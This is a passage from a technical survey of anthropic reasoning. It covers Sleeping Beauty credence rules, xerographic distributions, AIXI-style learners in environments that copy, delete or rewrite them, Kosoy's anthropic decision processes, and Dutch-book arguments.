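The labels are random and unconnected to the coin, but they affect the instance's credence because it conditions on "some instance saw 0110100111", which has 1,000 chances to be true after Tails and only one after Heads. An auditor who wrote down that label in advance, and then learned that some instance had seen it, would be right to adopt odds of 640 to 1 for Tails. But he might also have learned that no instance had seen it, which would have lowered his credence in Tails. The instance can't get that result, since it conditions on whatever label it sees. Before looking, it can therefore predict that its credence in Tails will rise from 1/2 to about 0.998. Schwarz found the same fault on a smaller scale in a case with two machines, where reading either label raised the program's credence that the copying device was faulty.

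Neal can reply that an agent should use all its evidence, and that people have so many distinctive memories that one more label makes no difference. This is a good reply for people, but not for a program whose instances differ only in the label. An operator could make such a program almost certain of Tails by adding ten random bits to its prompt, and return its credence to 1/2 by deleting them. Since neither change gives the program any information about the coin, this seems to be a fault in Neal's approach.

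The Elga rule gives odds of 1,000 to 1 both before and after the instance reads the label, so reading it causes no shift. This may favor the rule, because if an agent knows that any long label would move its odds to nearly 1,000 to 1, perhaps its odds should be there already. But the same reasoning counts against the rule's shift from 1 to 1 to 1,000 to 1 when the program resumes, which is just as predictable. SSA, with all the instances in the reference class, keeps the odds at 1 to 1 both when the program resumes and when the instance reads the label, but shifts them if the instance learns that it is number 1.

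### Whether exact duplicates add experiences

The figure of 640 is also the expected number of different labels among the 1,000 instances. Neal's rule in effect counts different experiences, so a second instance with the same label does not increase the count.

Bostrom has argued that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences rather than one. This matters to anyone who weights a run by the number of experiences in it that could be theirs. If every instance has its own experience, the odds of Tails are 1,000 to 1 with or without labels. If identical instances share one experience, the odds are 1 to 1 without labels and about 640 to 1 with 10-bit labels. In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom also wonders whether clearer or more focused moments should get more weight.

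An instance can't tell by examining its own experience whether exact duplicates add experiences, because its experience would be the same either way. We can use the Elga rule without answering this question if we define the rule over points, as Halpern does. But someone who justifies the rule by saying there are more experiences after Tails has to defend the claim that exact duplicates add experiences.

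### Testing a theory together with a location

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, reject reasoning as if we had been picked at random from a class of observers. They call this the selection fallacy, because we have no evidence that any such selection took place. For their example of possible life on Jupiter, *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) assumes 10^12 inhabitants if there are any. With about 6.6 billion humans and all intelligent beings in the reference class, SSA then gives odds of about 150 to 1 against life on Jupiter, before anyone has looked for it. Hartle and Srednicki add that if being human were the result of a random draw, the fact that they are both human would count as two draws and square the factor of 150, which is clearly wrong.

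Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, agrees that a theory isn't false just because it makes us atypical, but holds that such a theory gives our observations a low likelihood. It could still be more probable than its rivals if its prior is high enough.

On Hartle and Srednicki's original view, our data cannot distinguish between two theories if both make it certain that the data occur somewhere, however many exact copies each theory predicts. The Halpern–Tuttle rule gives the same result. Hartle and Srednicki's example is a universe that goes through many cycles, each of which is red or blue and has probability p of containing an observer. The probability that somebody sees red is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where n is the number of red cycles, which has the same form as the calculation for labels. If n is large, this probability is close to 1 whether all the cycles are red or only some, so seeing red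 barely favours the theory that they all are.

They later proposed making the assumption about location explicit. In *Science in a Very Large Universe* (Srednicki and Hartle, 2009), they call it the xerographic distribution, after the process used in photocopiers. If a theory T predicts N copies of our data, the xerographic distribution ξ gives the probability ξᵢ that we are copy i. The probability of seeing q next is then

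Σ ξᵢ × P(copy i sees q), summed over all the copies.

T doesn't determine ξ, so an observation tests the pair (T, ξ). We can give each pair a prior probability and update it by Bayes' rule.

Suppose that under T, 999 of a program's 1,000 instances are in a test environment and will get random noise next, while the last is connected to a real user and will get a sensible message. An instance should expect a sensible message with probability 1/1,000 if ξ is uniform, and with certainty if ξ puts all its weight on the connected instance. If a sensible message arrives, the odds of T paired with the second ξ, relative to T paired with the uniform ξ, rise by a factor of 1,000.

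Srednicki and Hartle (2010), in *The Xerographic Distribution*, use the same reasoning for Boltzmann brains. Suppose a theory predicts one ordinary observer with our data and a large number of Boltzmann brains. If ξ is uniform, we should expect our experience to become disordered within seconds. When it doesn't, we can reject the combination of the theory and the uniform ξ, but we may keep the theory if we assume that we are the ordinary observer. They defend this assumption by arguing that if we were Boltzmann brains, we couldn't trust the evidence that led us to the theory.

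The proposal makes hidden assumptions visible, but the test is weaker than it looks. A sensible message also supports a different theory, on which all 1,000 instances are connected to users, combined with a uniform ξ. The message therefore can't show whether the rejected pair failed because of its theory or its assumption about location. *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) finds a similar problem in multiverse models, where several pairs of theory and distribution may account for the same observation. The instances' results can also differ, because each instance tests an assumption about itself. If T is true, the 999 instances that get noise will conclude that the uniform ξ predicted their observation well.

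Data we already have can't settle the choice of ξ either. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) finds that, for any fixed theory, the best-performing distribution is the one that treats us as typical of observers with exactly our data. Srednicki and Hartle got the same result in the model with red and blue cycles and called it trivial. If we assume from the start that we are among the observers who see red, we naturally do well at explaining why we see red.

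### Evidence that every rule can use

A report that reaches every instance in the same form has the same effect under all the rules. If the operator tells every instance that there are 1,000 of them, in a shared report that is right 99% of the time, the odds of Tails are multiplied by 99. They become 99,000 to 1 under the Elga rule and 99 to 1 under the Halpern–Tuttle rule. If he instead gives each instance a separate report with its own independent 1% chance of error, the effect depends on the rule. When an instance is told that there is only one, the Elga rule and SSA still multiply the odds of Heads by 99. The Halpern–Tuttle rule leaves them almost unchanged, because at least one of 1,000 instances would probably get that report by mistake.

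The rules also agree on the final credence only if the evidence rules out one of the hypotheses. An instance number above 1 rules out Heads, and so does a message that could only have come from another instance. A reliable inspection that finds 999 of the 1,000 machines idle rules out Tails, but reading the number 1 does not. If no such evidence is available, the operator can make the shared report more reliable. If the report is wrong only once in a million times and gives the number of instances as one, even a program that follows the Elga rule will assign odds of about 1,000 to 1 that it is the only instance.

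## Learning in an environment that copies and deletes the learner

So far, the program has known the operator's plan and only had to work out where it is. A program that doesn't know the plan has to learn from its own history how the world responds to its actions. This is harder if the world sometimes copies or deletes the learner, because the histories that survive may be a biased sample of what happened.

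### AIXI has a single future

AIXI interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it chooses an action a and gets an observation o, which contains a reward r(o). Its history h is the complete record of its actions and observations. An environment ν assigns a probability ν(o | h, a) to each possible next observation. If the agent knew the environment, the value of an action would be

V(h, a) = Σ ν(o | h, a) × [r(o) + γV(hao)], summed over every observation o.

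Here hao is the history with the new action and observation added, and V(hao) is the value of the best next action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total.

An agent that knows the true environment and maximizes this value is called AIMU. AIXI doesn't know the environment, so it averages the value over all computable environments, using the universal prior as weights. As its history grows, it rules out environments that would have produced different observations.

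The formula assumes that exactly one observation comes next. If the environment copies the agent, several observations may continue the same history, and the formula doesn't specify which of them count.

### Slots, copy sets and histories

Orseau's *The Multi-slot Framework* (2014) extends the theory to agents that an environment can copy and delete. A slot is a memory space, such as a computer, that holds at most one agent. Each step has three stages.

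1. The agent in every occupied slot chooses an action.
2. The environment gives each occupied slot i a copy set, which lists the slots that will hold a copy of its agent. An empty set deletes the agent, the set {j} moves it to slot j, and the set {i, j} leaves it in place and adds a copy in j.
3. The environment makes all the copies at once and sends an observation to each occupied slot.

An agent doesn't see its slot number, the copy sets or what other agents do, unless its observations reveal them. Its history follows its own line of copies, so an agent that went from slot 8 to slot 2 and then to slot 3 remembers what it did and saw in each. Two copies have the same history until their observations differ. Each step adds one entry to the history, so every agent can tell the time by counting entries. This makes the system synchronous.

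To get provable results, Orseau assumes that what happens to an agent depends only on its own history, its action and the slot numbers involved, so copies can't affect each other. He adds this restriction because nobody had a good theory of how several ideal agents would learn about one another.

### How an agent estimates its slot

An agent in this framework needs a credence about its slot, because its next observation may depend on it. Write hᵢ for the history in slot i. An agent with history h assigns slot i the probability

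P(i | h) = ν(hᵢ = h) / Σ ν(hⱼ = h), summed over every slot j.

In a deterministic environment, the sum is simply the number of agents with history h, so the agent divides its credence equally among them.

If the environment involves chance, the formula gives the same credences as the Elga rule. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin, moves the program to slot 1 after Heads, and copies it to slots 2 and 3 after Tails. Each of the three slots has a 1/2 probability of containing the program's history. The program therefore assigns 1/3 to each slot, and so 1/3 to Heads.

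A learner may get a different answer for the same situation if the modeller instead describes Heads and Tails as two deterministic environments with equal prior weight. The slot estimate then applies within each environment, and the learner averages the environments' values using their prior weights. Heads keeps half of the total weight however many copies there are after Tails, as under the Halpern–Tuttle rule. The result depends on whether the modeller puts the coin toss inside one environment or treats Heads and Tails as separate environments, although this choice makes no difference to the program.

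### Whose rewards the agent should count

Orseau lists many possible answers to the question of which future observations belong to an agent. The agent might count what its first copy observes, or what every agent with the same history observes, whether or not they share an ancestor. It might also count only the observations in prime-numbered slots. Orseau develops three of the more natural answers.

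**The copy-centered agent** counts the rewards of all its copies. It can't give each of them a weight of 1, because the total might be infinite. For example, if the number of copies doubles at every step and γ is 0.9, the discounted total grows by a factor of 1.8 per step. Orseau therefore divides the weight equally among the copies made at each step, a choice he calls arbitrary. Writing i→j for "the environment copies the agent in slot i to slot j", the weight of a copy is

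P(j | i, h, a) = ν(i→j | h, a) / Σ ν(i→k | h, a), summed over every slot k.

The value of an action is then

V_cpy(h, a) = Σᵢ P(i | h) Σⱼ P(j | i, h, a) Σₒ ν(i→j, o | h, a) × [r(o) + γV_cpy(hao)].

The agent estimates its present slot, weights the copies it would have from there, and adds up their expected rewards.

**The static slot-centered agent** counts only the rewards in one fixed slot. Orseau compares this to caring about the balance of a single bank account. For slot i, the value is

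V_sta,i(h, a) = Σₒ ν(i→i, o | h, a, on i throughout) × [r(o) + γV_sta,i(hao)].

The condition "on i throughout" means that the formula covers only cases where the agent has never left slot i. All of the agent's copies care about the same slot.

**The dynamic slot-centered agent** cares about whichever slot it is in now. It averages over its possible slots:

V_dyn(h, a) = Σᵢ P(i | h) V_dyn,i(h, a), where

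V_dyn,i(h, a) = Σₒ ν(i→i, o | h, a) × [r(o) + γV_dyn,i(hao, a′)].

The future agent in slot i will choose the action a′ based on its own history. The present agent has to take this choice into account because the two agents may want different things. Suppose the present agent knows it is in slot 1, and the environment is about to copy it to slots 1 and 2 with identical observations. The future agent in slot 1 won't know which slot it is in, so it will act partly for the benefit of slot 2. The present agent cares only about slot 1 but has to plan around that behaviour.

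The same requirement unexpectedly makes the copy-centered agent's weights depend on when the copies' rewards first differ. In Dai's example, an operator copies a program from machine A to machine B and then copies the instance on B to machine C. If the machines' rewards first differ in the step when the second copying happens, the formula gives A, B and C weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the rewards first differ one step later, all three instances already have the same history and each estimates its slot afresh, so the weights are 1/3 each. The results differ because the formula splits an instance's weight between the copies it is about to have, but counts instances equally when estimating the agent's present location.

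The weight each copy should get depends on the goal. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) presents a learning method for an agent that copies itself to reach a goal. The method adds up the costs of all the copies but counts only the best copy's success.

### Moving with and without an overlap

In a companion paper, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (Orseau, 2014), these agents choose whether to move to another slot. In the first experiment, cut and paste, there is only ever one agent. If it stays, it gets a reward R′. If it chooses to move, the environment transfers it to the next slot, where it gets R.

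The copy-centered agent moves whenever R is greater than R′. The dynamic slot-centered agent never moves if R′ is positive, because it places no value on anything that happens after it leaves its slot. The static agent for the first slot also stays.

In the second experiment, the environment copies first and deletes later. If the agent chooses to copy itself, the new copy gets R, while the original stays where it is, gets 0, and disappears one step later. As with cut and paste, one agent ends up in the new slot, but here two agents exist for one step.

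This brief overlap greatly changes what the copy-centered agent will accept. If it never copies, it gets R′ at every step, which is worth R′/(1 − γ). If it always copies, half of the weight goes to an original that gets nothing. The other half goes to a copy that gets R and then faces the same choice, so V = ½(R + γV), which gives V = R/(2 − γ). Copying is better only if

R > R′ × (2 − γ)/(1 − γ).

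At γ = 0.9, R must be more than 11 times R′, and at γ = 0.99 it must be more than 101 times R′.

The threshold is the same for an agent that copies itself once and then stays put. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth 10R′, while copying once is worth (R + 9R′)/2 because the agent gives half the weight to an instance with no future. R must therefore exceed 11R′ to make up for losing half of what the agent would otherwise have earned. Shortening the overlap would not help, since the loss doesn't depend on how long the original survives.

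The figure of 11 depends on the equal weights, which Orseau chose only to keep the values finite. If the agent gave the surviving copy a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the threshold at γ = 0.9 would fall to about 2.1 times R′. With a weight of 1, the agent would copy itself whenever R was greater than R′, as in cut and paste. In Orseau's slides for the two papers, the equal weights mean either that the agent "cares" about all its copies or that it predicts it will "become" one of them without knowing which. On the first interpretation, an operator could choose different weights. On the second, the weights are predictions, and the operator would need a reason to think that one future is more likely than the other.

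| Agent | Cut and paste | Copy, paste and delayed delete |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-centered AIMU | moves if R > R′ | copies if R > R′(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) |
| Dynamic slot-centered AIMU (R′ > 0) | never moves | never copies |
| AIXI, after a suitable history | moves if R > R′ | copies if R > R′ |

### Why AIXI never expects deletion

AIXI has no concept of slots, but it can still accumulate a history in these environments. Orseau proves that after some histories, it chooses the higher reward in both experiments, however small the difference between the rewards. In the second experiment, an agent that still has a choice about copying has always been the copy that got R. Its history matches the one it would have in an ordinary environment that gives R for one action and R′ for the other, so AIXI learns to expect R.

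Suppose the agent copies itself ten times in a row. Ten originals get a reward of 0 and are deleted, while the survivor remembers ten rewards of R and no deletions. Each original sees the 0, contrary to its prediction, and chooses one more action before it is deleted, but no later agent inherits that memory. Rolling back a deployed agent can bias its record in the same way.

More experience doesn't correct the error, because AIXI's forecast is right about every reward that the survivor remembers. The forecast is wrong for half of the instances that exist immediately after each copying. Someone who divides probability equally between the two copies at each split would say that the agent should expect a 0 with probability 1/2 each time. Whether to call AIXI's forecast a mistake depends on whether the doomed instance is one of the agent's own futures. Orseau treats it as a kind of anthropic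 effect.

### A sense of identity based on habit

Orseau also combines AIXI's learning with the copy-centered and slot-centered values. He expects these learners to behave much like AIXI if they start with all computable environments, since nothing they observe shows that copies exist. To make them aware of the copying, he restricts their hypotheses to environments that copy and delete agents as in the second experiment, under any computable rule for choosing the slots. The copy-centered learner then behaves exactly like the copy-centered AIMU, because slot numbers don't affect its values.

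Orseau proves that the static slot-centered learner, by contrast, will keep following a fixed computable policy of its own accord if it is forced to follow that policy for long enough from the start. The result assumes that copying and staying give the same positive reward. For example, if the learner was forced either to always copy itself or to never do so, it will continue the same way.

The proof depends on how the learner values its hypotheses. It cares only about slot 1, so environments in which it has already left slot 1 contribute nothing. In a first group of the remaining environments, the habitual policy keeps it in slot 1 forever, and in a second group, the policy eventually takes it out. The second group's total weight shrinks towards 0 as the history grows, while the first group's stays fixed. The first group always includes an environment that would move the learner out of slot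 1 if it broke its habit. Breaking the habit would forfeit that environment's whole contribution, which eventually exceeds anything the learner could gain from the second group.

For example, suppose the first group has a weight of 0.5, including 0.1 for the environments that punish any deviation. Following the habit is worth at least 0.5 × R/(1 − γ). Deviating is worth less than (0.4 + ε) × R/(1 − γ), where ε is the remaining weight of the second group, so the learner keeps to its habit once ε is below 0.1. The same bounds show that the habit can survive a small incentive to break it. If the learner has always stayed and ε is negligible, it will refuse to copy itself for any reward up to 1.25 times R′.

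Orseau illustrates the question with a person who is duplicated in her sleep each night, after which one copy wakes in a blue room and the other dies in a red one. After 1,000 nights, the survivor remembers only blue rooms and must decide whether to agree to another night. The static learner would agree if it had always done so before. It never gets evidence about its slot number, but it plans as if it had always been in slot 1 because the cases in which it has left that slot have no value for it.

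### A hypothesis that no history can refute

Copying creates another difficulty for learners. Orseau describes an environment that copies every agent into two slots at each step and sends a 0 to one copy and a 1 to the other. After t steps there are 2^t agents, and each possible string of t observations is the history of exactly one agent. So for any ordinary deterministic environment with observations 0 and 1, at every step exactly one agent has a history that fits it.

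From inside, an environment that tosses a fair coin for each observation looks similar to the copying environment. The coin-tossing environment assigns any particular string of length t a probability of 2^−t, so each new observation halves its weight. The copying environment is certain to produce the string somewhere, so in Orseau's framework it keeps its full weight forever. This is a version of the freak observer problem.

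This environment does little harm by itself, because its observations don't depend on what the agent does and so can't favour one action over another. Orseau notes that swapping the 0 and the 1 depending on the action would give the environment some predictive power. We could remove the problem by multiplying an environment's weight by the share of copies that have the learner's history. The copying environment would then lose half its weight at each step, as the coin does.

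### Learning as a random member of a growing population

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy starts from the population of copies instead. Suppose a robot repeatedly makes one of two equally likely observations, and ten copies of it continue after the first but only one after the second. If we pick a robot at random much later, about 10/11 of its memories of these events should be of the first observation. A robot that estimated the frequency from its own memory would get about 10/11, although the physical frequency is 1/2.

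To study this, Kosoy defines an anthropic Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the present state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. In her version, they determine the probability of each possible collection of next states, with one state for each robot that continues. The robots never lose their memories, and each tries to maximize the discounted reward along its own history.

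In her simplest example there are two states and nothing to decide. A robot in state s₀ goes to s₁. A robot in s₁ becomes two robots, one in s₀ and one in s₁. Starting with one robot in s₀, the robots remember these histories:

| Step | Histories | Share that begin s₀s₁s₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₀s₁ | none yet |
| 2 | s₀s₁s₀, s₀s₁s₁ | 1/2 |
| 3 | s₀s₁s₀s₁, s₀s₁s₁s₀, s₀s₁s₁s₁ | 1/3 |

At step 2, half of the robots remember going back to s₀ after their first visit to s₁. At step 3, only a third do, because the robot in s₁ divided and the one in s₀ didn't. No single probability for that transition is right for a random robot at both steps. The share is 2/5 at step 4 and 3/8 at step 5, and eventually settles at about 0.38.

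For a population with finitely many states and no choices, Kosoy gives a formula for the long-run figures. Let E(t | s) be the expected number of robots in state t that one robot in state s produces in a step. If every state can eventually lead to every other, there is a set of positive numbers η, unique up to scale, such that Σₜ E(t | s)ηₜ = ληₛ for some growth rate λ. These numbers form an eigenvector of the matrix E, and each ηₛ measures how many descendants a robot in state s will have in the long run compared with robots in other states. The subjective probability of going from s to t is then

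S(t | s) = E(t | s)ηₜ / Σ E(u | s)η_u, summed over every state u.

In the example, λ is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and η for s₁ is 1.618 times η for s₀. The probability of going from s₁ to s₀ is therefore 1/(1 + 1.618), or about 0.38, the value the shares settled at. A conventional learner could in principle use these fixed probabilities.

This no longer works in general once the robots can choose. Kosoy's second example has two states, s₀ and s₁, and three actions. Action a turns one robot in s₀ into two and leaves a robot in s₁ alone. Action b turns one robot in s₁ into two and leaves a robot in s₀ alone. Action c sends a robot to s₀ or s₁ with probability 1/2 each. If 100 robots choose c, about 50 end up in each state. If they all choose a next, there are about 100 robots in s₀ and 50 in s₁, so about 2/3 of them remember that c led to s₀. If they all choose b instead, about 1/3 remember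 that.

So the probability that c leads to s₀, as a randomly chosen robot will later remember it, depends on what the robots do after c. Kosoy compares this to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already filled a box according to what it expects you to choose. A conventional learner assumes that an action's result doesn't depend on later actions, and no hypothesis with that assumption gives the right probability for both policies.

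### Kosoy's infra-Bayesian proposal

Kosoy suggests using infra-Bayesianism for the population of robots. In this theory, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. The agent chooses the policy that does best in the worst case, as if an adversary called Murphy picked the distribution from the set.

1. Murphy picks a time n and guesses the policy that the robots follow until then.
2. A simulation runs the population under that policy up to time n and picks one robot's history at random.
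3. The agent then receives the observations in that history, one by one.
4. If the agent takes an action that differs from the one in the history, it goes to "Nirvana", where it gets the maximum reward. It also goes there after time n.

Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he has no reason to guess a policy the agent won't follow. This lets the observations depend on later actions without contradiction, since the history is complete before the agent starts. The hypothesis agrees with what an average robot remembers at any chosen time. Kosoy argues that if the robots can learn the hypothesis, their average reward late in the process will be close to the best it guarantees.

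Kosoy also expects the result to hold for any fixed way of weighting the robots. If so, an agent wouldn't have to choose between counting methods, because it could be rational under each of them at once. This would be an attractive way out of the anthropic trilemma. However, the proposal is an unreviewed forum sketch, and it assumes that the hypothesis is learnable. Kosoy thinks the guaranteed reward should equal the highest possible average, but says this still needs checking. She also outlines a larger framework for robots that can't trust their memories, but hasn't worked it out.

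The difficulty Kosoy addresses also depends on counting every robot equally at each time. If a robot's weight is instead divided among its successors, the share of weight on robots that remember going from s₁ to s₀ stays at 1/2 in her first example. In the second, half the weight stays with the robots that c sent to s₀, whatever they do next. A conventional learner could handle both cases, but most robots might then have memories that don't match its predictions, which is the outcome she wants to avoid.

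### Memories that the environment can rewrite

Orseau's slots and Kosoy's robots keep accurate records, although some are lost. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring consider an environment that can also change what an agent remembers, and ask whether an agent with unlimited computing power could detect the changes.

An agent can sometimes detect that its record has been falsified. If it chooses its actions by a fixed rule, it can check whether it would have taken each action in the record. An action that it would not have taken proves that the record is false. But the environment can avoid this test by running the agent for 100 steps, deleting the last 50 steps of its record, changing the last remaining observation, and letting the agent continue from there. If the environment keeps repeating this process, then after 10,000 steps the agent has a record of about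 5,000 steps with 100 altered observations, and it would have taken every action in that record.

A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that an environment could still fool some agents infinitely often with false records of the right length. An agent that tries only to predict its observations may eventually behave predictably. The environment can then work out what the agent would have done in a different past and write a complete record of that past. In their example, the agent's memory alternates between a past of all zeros and a past of all ones. They argue that AIXI has the same weakness. An agent that seeks knowledge is harder to fool because it keeps choosing unpredictable actions, so an environment could alter its record only finitely many times without detection. Orseau and Ring argue for these claims about agents with clocks but do not fully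 prove them.

The paper does prove that randomness can help an agent with an unreliable memory. In its example, the environment gives the agent the same memory after each of its first two actions. From then on, the reward is 1 if the agent's action differs from its second action. Otherwise the reward is 0 and the environment restores the same memory. A deterministic agent always responds to that memory in the same way, so it gets 0 forever. An agent that picks between two actions at random gets 1/2 on average. With |A| actions, the average should be 1 − 1/|A|. The paper gives 1/|A|, but the two are equal only when |A| = 2.

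This result applies directly to a program that an operator keeps restoring from one saved state. A random-number generator helps only if the operator doesn't restore its seed as well.

Orseau and Ring also ask what an agent should believe if it has only its present memory m and doesn't know the time. For deterministic environments without actions, they propose the weight

W(m) = Σ w_q × (1/Γ) × Σ γₜ.

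The first sum covers every environment q, with prior weight w_q, and the second covers every time t at which q produces the memory m. The discounts γₜ give later times less weight, and Γ is their total.

This rule counts every occurrence of a memory, like the Elga rule, but gives later ones less weight. In Sleeping Beauty, suppose Heads and Tails are two environments with equal prior weight, and the wakings after Tails are one step apart. With γₜ = γ^t, Beauty's credence in Heads is γ/(2γ + γ²), or 1/(2 + γ). This is about 0.345 at γ = 0.9 and approaches 1/3 as γ approaches 1. After Tails, she should think Monday slightly more likely than Tuesday because it comes first. Orseau and Ring introduce the discount to keep the total finite. They note that counting only the first occurrence of a memory would make the discount unnecessary, but they aren't sure that this would give the right probability.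 In Sleeping Beauty, counting only first occurrences without a discount would give Heads a probability of 1/2.

The problem is harder when the agent chooses actions, because to choose one it needs to know how likely its present memory is. That likelihood depends on its earlier actions, which it chose by the same calculation. Orseau and Ring avoid this regress by averaging over all the action sequences that could have led to the memory. They acknowledge that there may be no single correct way to assign these probabilities.

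### Embedded versions of AIXI

More recent work tries to make AIXI part of its world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study "joint AIXI", which predicts its own actions as well as its inputs. They prove that its predictions can fail even in an environment where each input simply repeats the agent's last action. The failure requires a specially chosen, uncomputable sequence of actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. Rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities to add up to 1 solves the problem for deterministic environments.

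Joint AIXI still has one sequence of actions and inputs, and Wyeth and Hutter don't consider copying. The agent predicts its own actions, which removes part of the boundary between agent and world, but this doesn't determine which sequence is its own if the world contains several that begin the same way. Wyeth and Hutter review an earlier model by Orseau and Ring in which the agent is just a collection of bits inside the environment's computation. That model could in principle represent duplicates, but they doubt that it assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

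Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) consider identical agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each agent's hypotheses describe whole "universes", including the agent itself and any other agents. Under the universal prior, a universe with two similar agents is more probable than one with two equally complex but unrelated agents. If an agent's program takes 10,000 bits, adding a second agent that runs the same program takes only a few more bits, whereas adding an unrelated program of the same complexity takes about another 10,000. An agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence of what a copy will do.

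In this theory, however, a copy is another agent. A multi-agent environment has a fixed number of agents, and each predicts the actions and inputs in its own history. The environment can't turn one agent into two, so an agent never has to divide its expectations between successors. The theory can use a special symbol to represent the end of the whole universe, including the agent, but this is different from deleting one of two instances while the other continues. Meulemans and colleagues also leave out cases in which an agent or its environment changes the agent's policy.

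## Turning credences into choices, and what bets can show

Bets are the usual test of a credence. An agent with credence 1/2 in Heads should pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands Heads. If its credences are inconsistent, a bookmaker may be able to sell it tickets that lose money whatever happens. The test is harder to interpret when an operator copies or restarts the agent. Several instances in one run may each buy a ticket, so the value of a purchase depends on how the bookmaker settles the tickets and on what the other instances do.

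### Three ways to settle the same bet

Halpern compares three betting games for Sleeping Beauty. Suppose Beauty can pay x dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed Tails.

| How the bookmaker runs the bet | Gain after Heads | Gain after Tails | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells and settles a ticket at every waking | −x | 2(1 − x) | 2/3 |
| Offers one at every waking, settles once per experiment | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
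| Offers one at a single waking | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |

The break-even prices depend only on the fair coin. In the first game, always buying has an expected gain of ½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x), which is positive if x is below 2/3. Beauty should pay up to 2/3 of a dollar per ticket even if her credence in Tails on waking is 1/2, because she buys two winning tickets if the coin lands Tails and only one losing ticket if it lands Heads.

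In the third game, someone else picks the day of the offer if the coin lands Tails. If Beauty knows this, getting an offer changes her information set, which now has one point on each run. The Halpern–Tuttle rule and the Elga rule then both give Tails a probability of 1/2, so we can't use this game to distinguish between them. Halpern thinks the first game suits someone who wants to give as many correct answers as possible, and the third suits someone who wants their current answer to be correct.

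### A sure loss for each answer

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock described one against a credence of 1/2 in Heads. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket for $15 that pays $30 if the coin lands Tails. At each waking, he sells her a ticket for $10 that pays $20 if the coin landed Heads. If her credence in Heads is 1/2 throughout, every ticket is fairly priced, and a discount of a few cents would make her want to buy.

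| Coin | Sunday's ticket | Monday's ticket | Tuesday's ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −$15 | +$10 | none | −$5 |
| Tails | +$15 | −$10 | −$10 | −$5 |

Hitchcock's bookmaker sleeps and wakes on the same schedule as Beauty, so he knows no more than she does.

Halpern replies with a mirror image of this book, against a credence of 1/3 in Heads. The Sunday ticket again costs $15, but it pays $30 if the coin lands Heads. At each waking, Beauty can buy a ticket for $20 that pays $30 if the coin landed Tails. This seems fair to someone whose credence in Tails is 2/3, since 2/3 of $30 is $20. The bookmaker settles at the end and counts the second ticket only once, even if she bought it twice. After Heads she gains $15 and loses $20, and after Tails she loses $15 and gains $10, so she again loses $5 either way.

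In *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, Briggs (2009) objects that this kind of book depends on deception. An agent who knows how the bookmaker works must still be willing to buy. If he sells the second ticket only on Monday, Beauty can infer from his offer that it is Monday, and her credence in Tails falls to 1/2. If he sells and settles it on both days, she makes $5 after Tails. But Briggs leaves out the once-per-experiment accounting, which Halpern's bookmaker can explain openly.

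Halpern's Dutch book has a different weakness. If Beauty expects to buy the ticket at any other waking too, buying it now adds nothing to her winnings after Tails and costs her $20 after Heads. She therefore has a good reason to refuse, even with a credence of 2/3 in Tails, unless she treats her present choice as settling what she does on the other day.

### Causal and evidential reasoning

Hitchcock's book also depends on how Beauty thinks about her other waking. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action by what it would cause, and holds fixed whatever the agent does elsewhere. Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates it by what the agent should expect, given that it takes the action. Beauty is in the same state at both Tails wakings, so if she buys a ticket now, she can expect to buy one on the other day too.

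If Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2, whether she buys Hitchcock's second ticket depends on her decision theory. As a causal decision theorist, she compares a 1/2 chance of gaining $10 with a 1/2 chance of losing $10 and is willing to buy. As an evidential decision theorist, she expects to lose $20 after Tails, because she would buy twice. The expected value is then ½ × 10 − ½ × 20, or −$5, so she refuses and Hitchcock's book fails. Frank Arntzenius had pointed out this difference in 2002.

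Briggs adds a book against evidential decision theorists who follow the Elga rule. Sunday's ticket gains $15 after Heads and loses $15 after Tails. The ticket at each waking loses $20 after Heads and gains $5 after Tails, so the total is −$5 either way. Briggs's book has the same totals as Halpern's, but it splits the $10 gain between the two Tails wakings and so needs no special accounting. The next table gives the expected value, in dollars, that Beauty assigns to buying each book's second ticket.

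| Credences and decision theory | Hitchcock's second ticket | Briggs's second ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern–Tuttle rule, causal | 0 | −7.50 |
| Halpern–Tuttle rule, evidential | −5 | −5 |
| Elga rule, causal | −3.33 | −3.33 |
| Elga rule, evidential | −10 | 0 |

A small discount makes a value of 0 positive, so Beauty buys. The first and last agents therefore each accept one of the books, and the other two refuse both.

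Briggs proves a general version of this. Let P(r) be the probability of run r, n(r) the number of points on it in the information set, and X(r) the payoff from accepting the bet once. A causal agent that follows the Elga rule accepts if

Σ [n(r) × P(r)] × X(r) > 0.

An evidential agent that follows the Halpern–Tuttle rule uses P(r) as its weight but counts the payoff n(r) times, so it accepts if

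Σ P(r) × [n(r) × X(r)] > 0.

The sums are equal, and both measure the expected gain, before the run starts, from accepting the bet every time. To show that such an agent is safe from Dutch books, Briggs compares it to an imaginary agent that makes one suitably enlarged bet per run and updates by conditionalization. Any Dutch book against the real agent would also work against the imaginary one, and an earlier theorem by Paul Teller rules that out.

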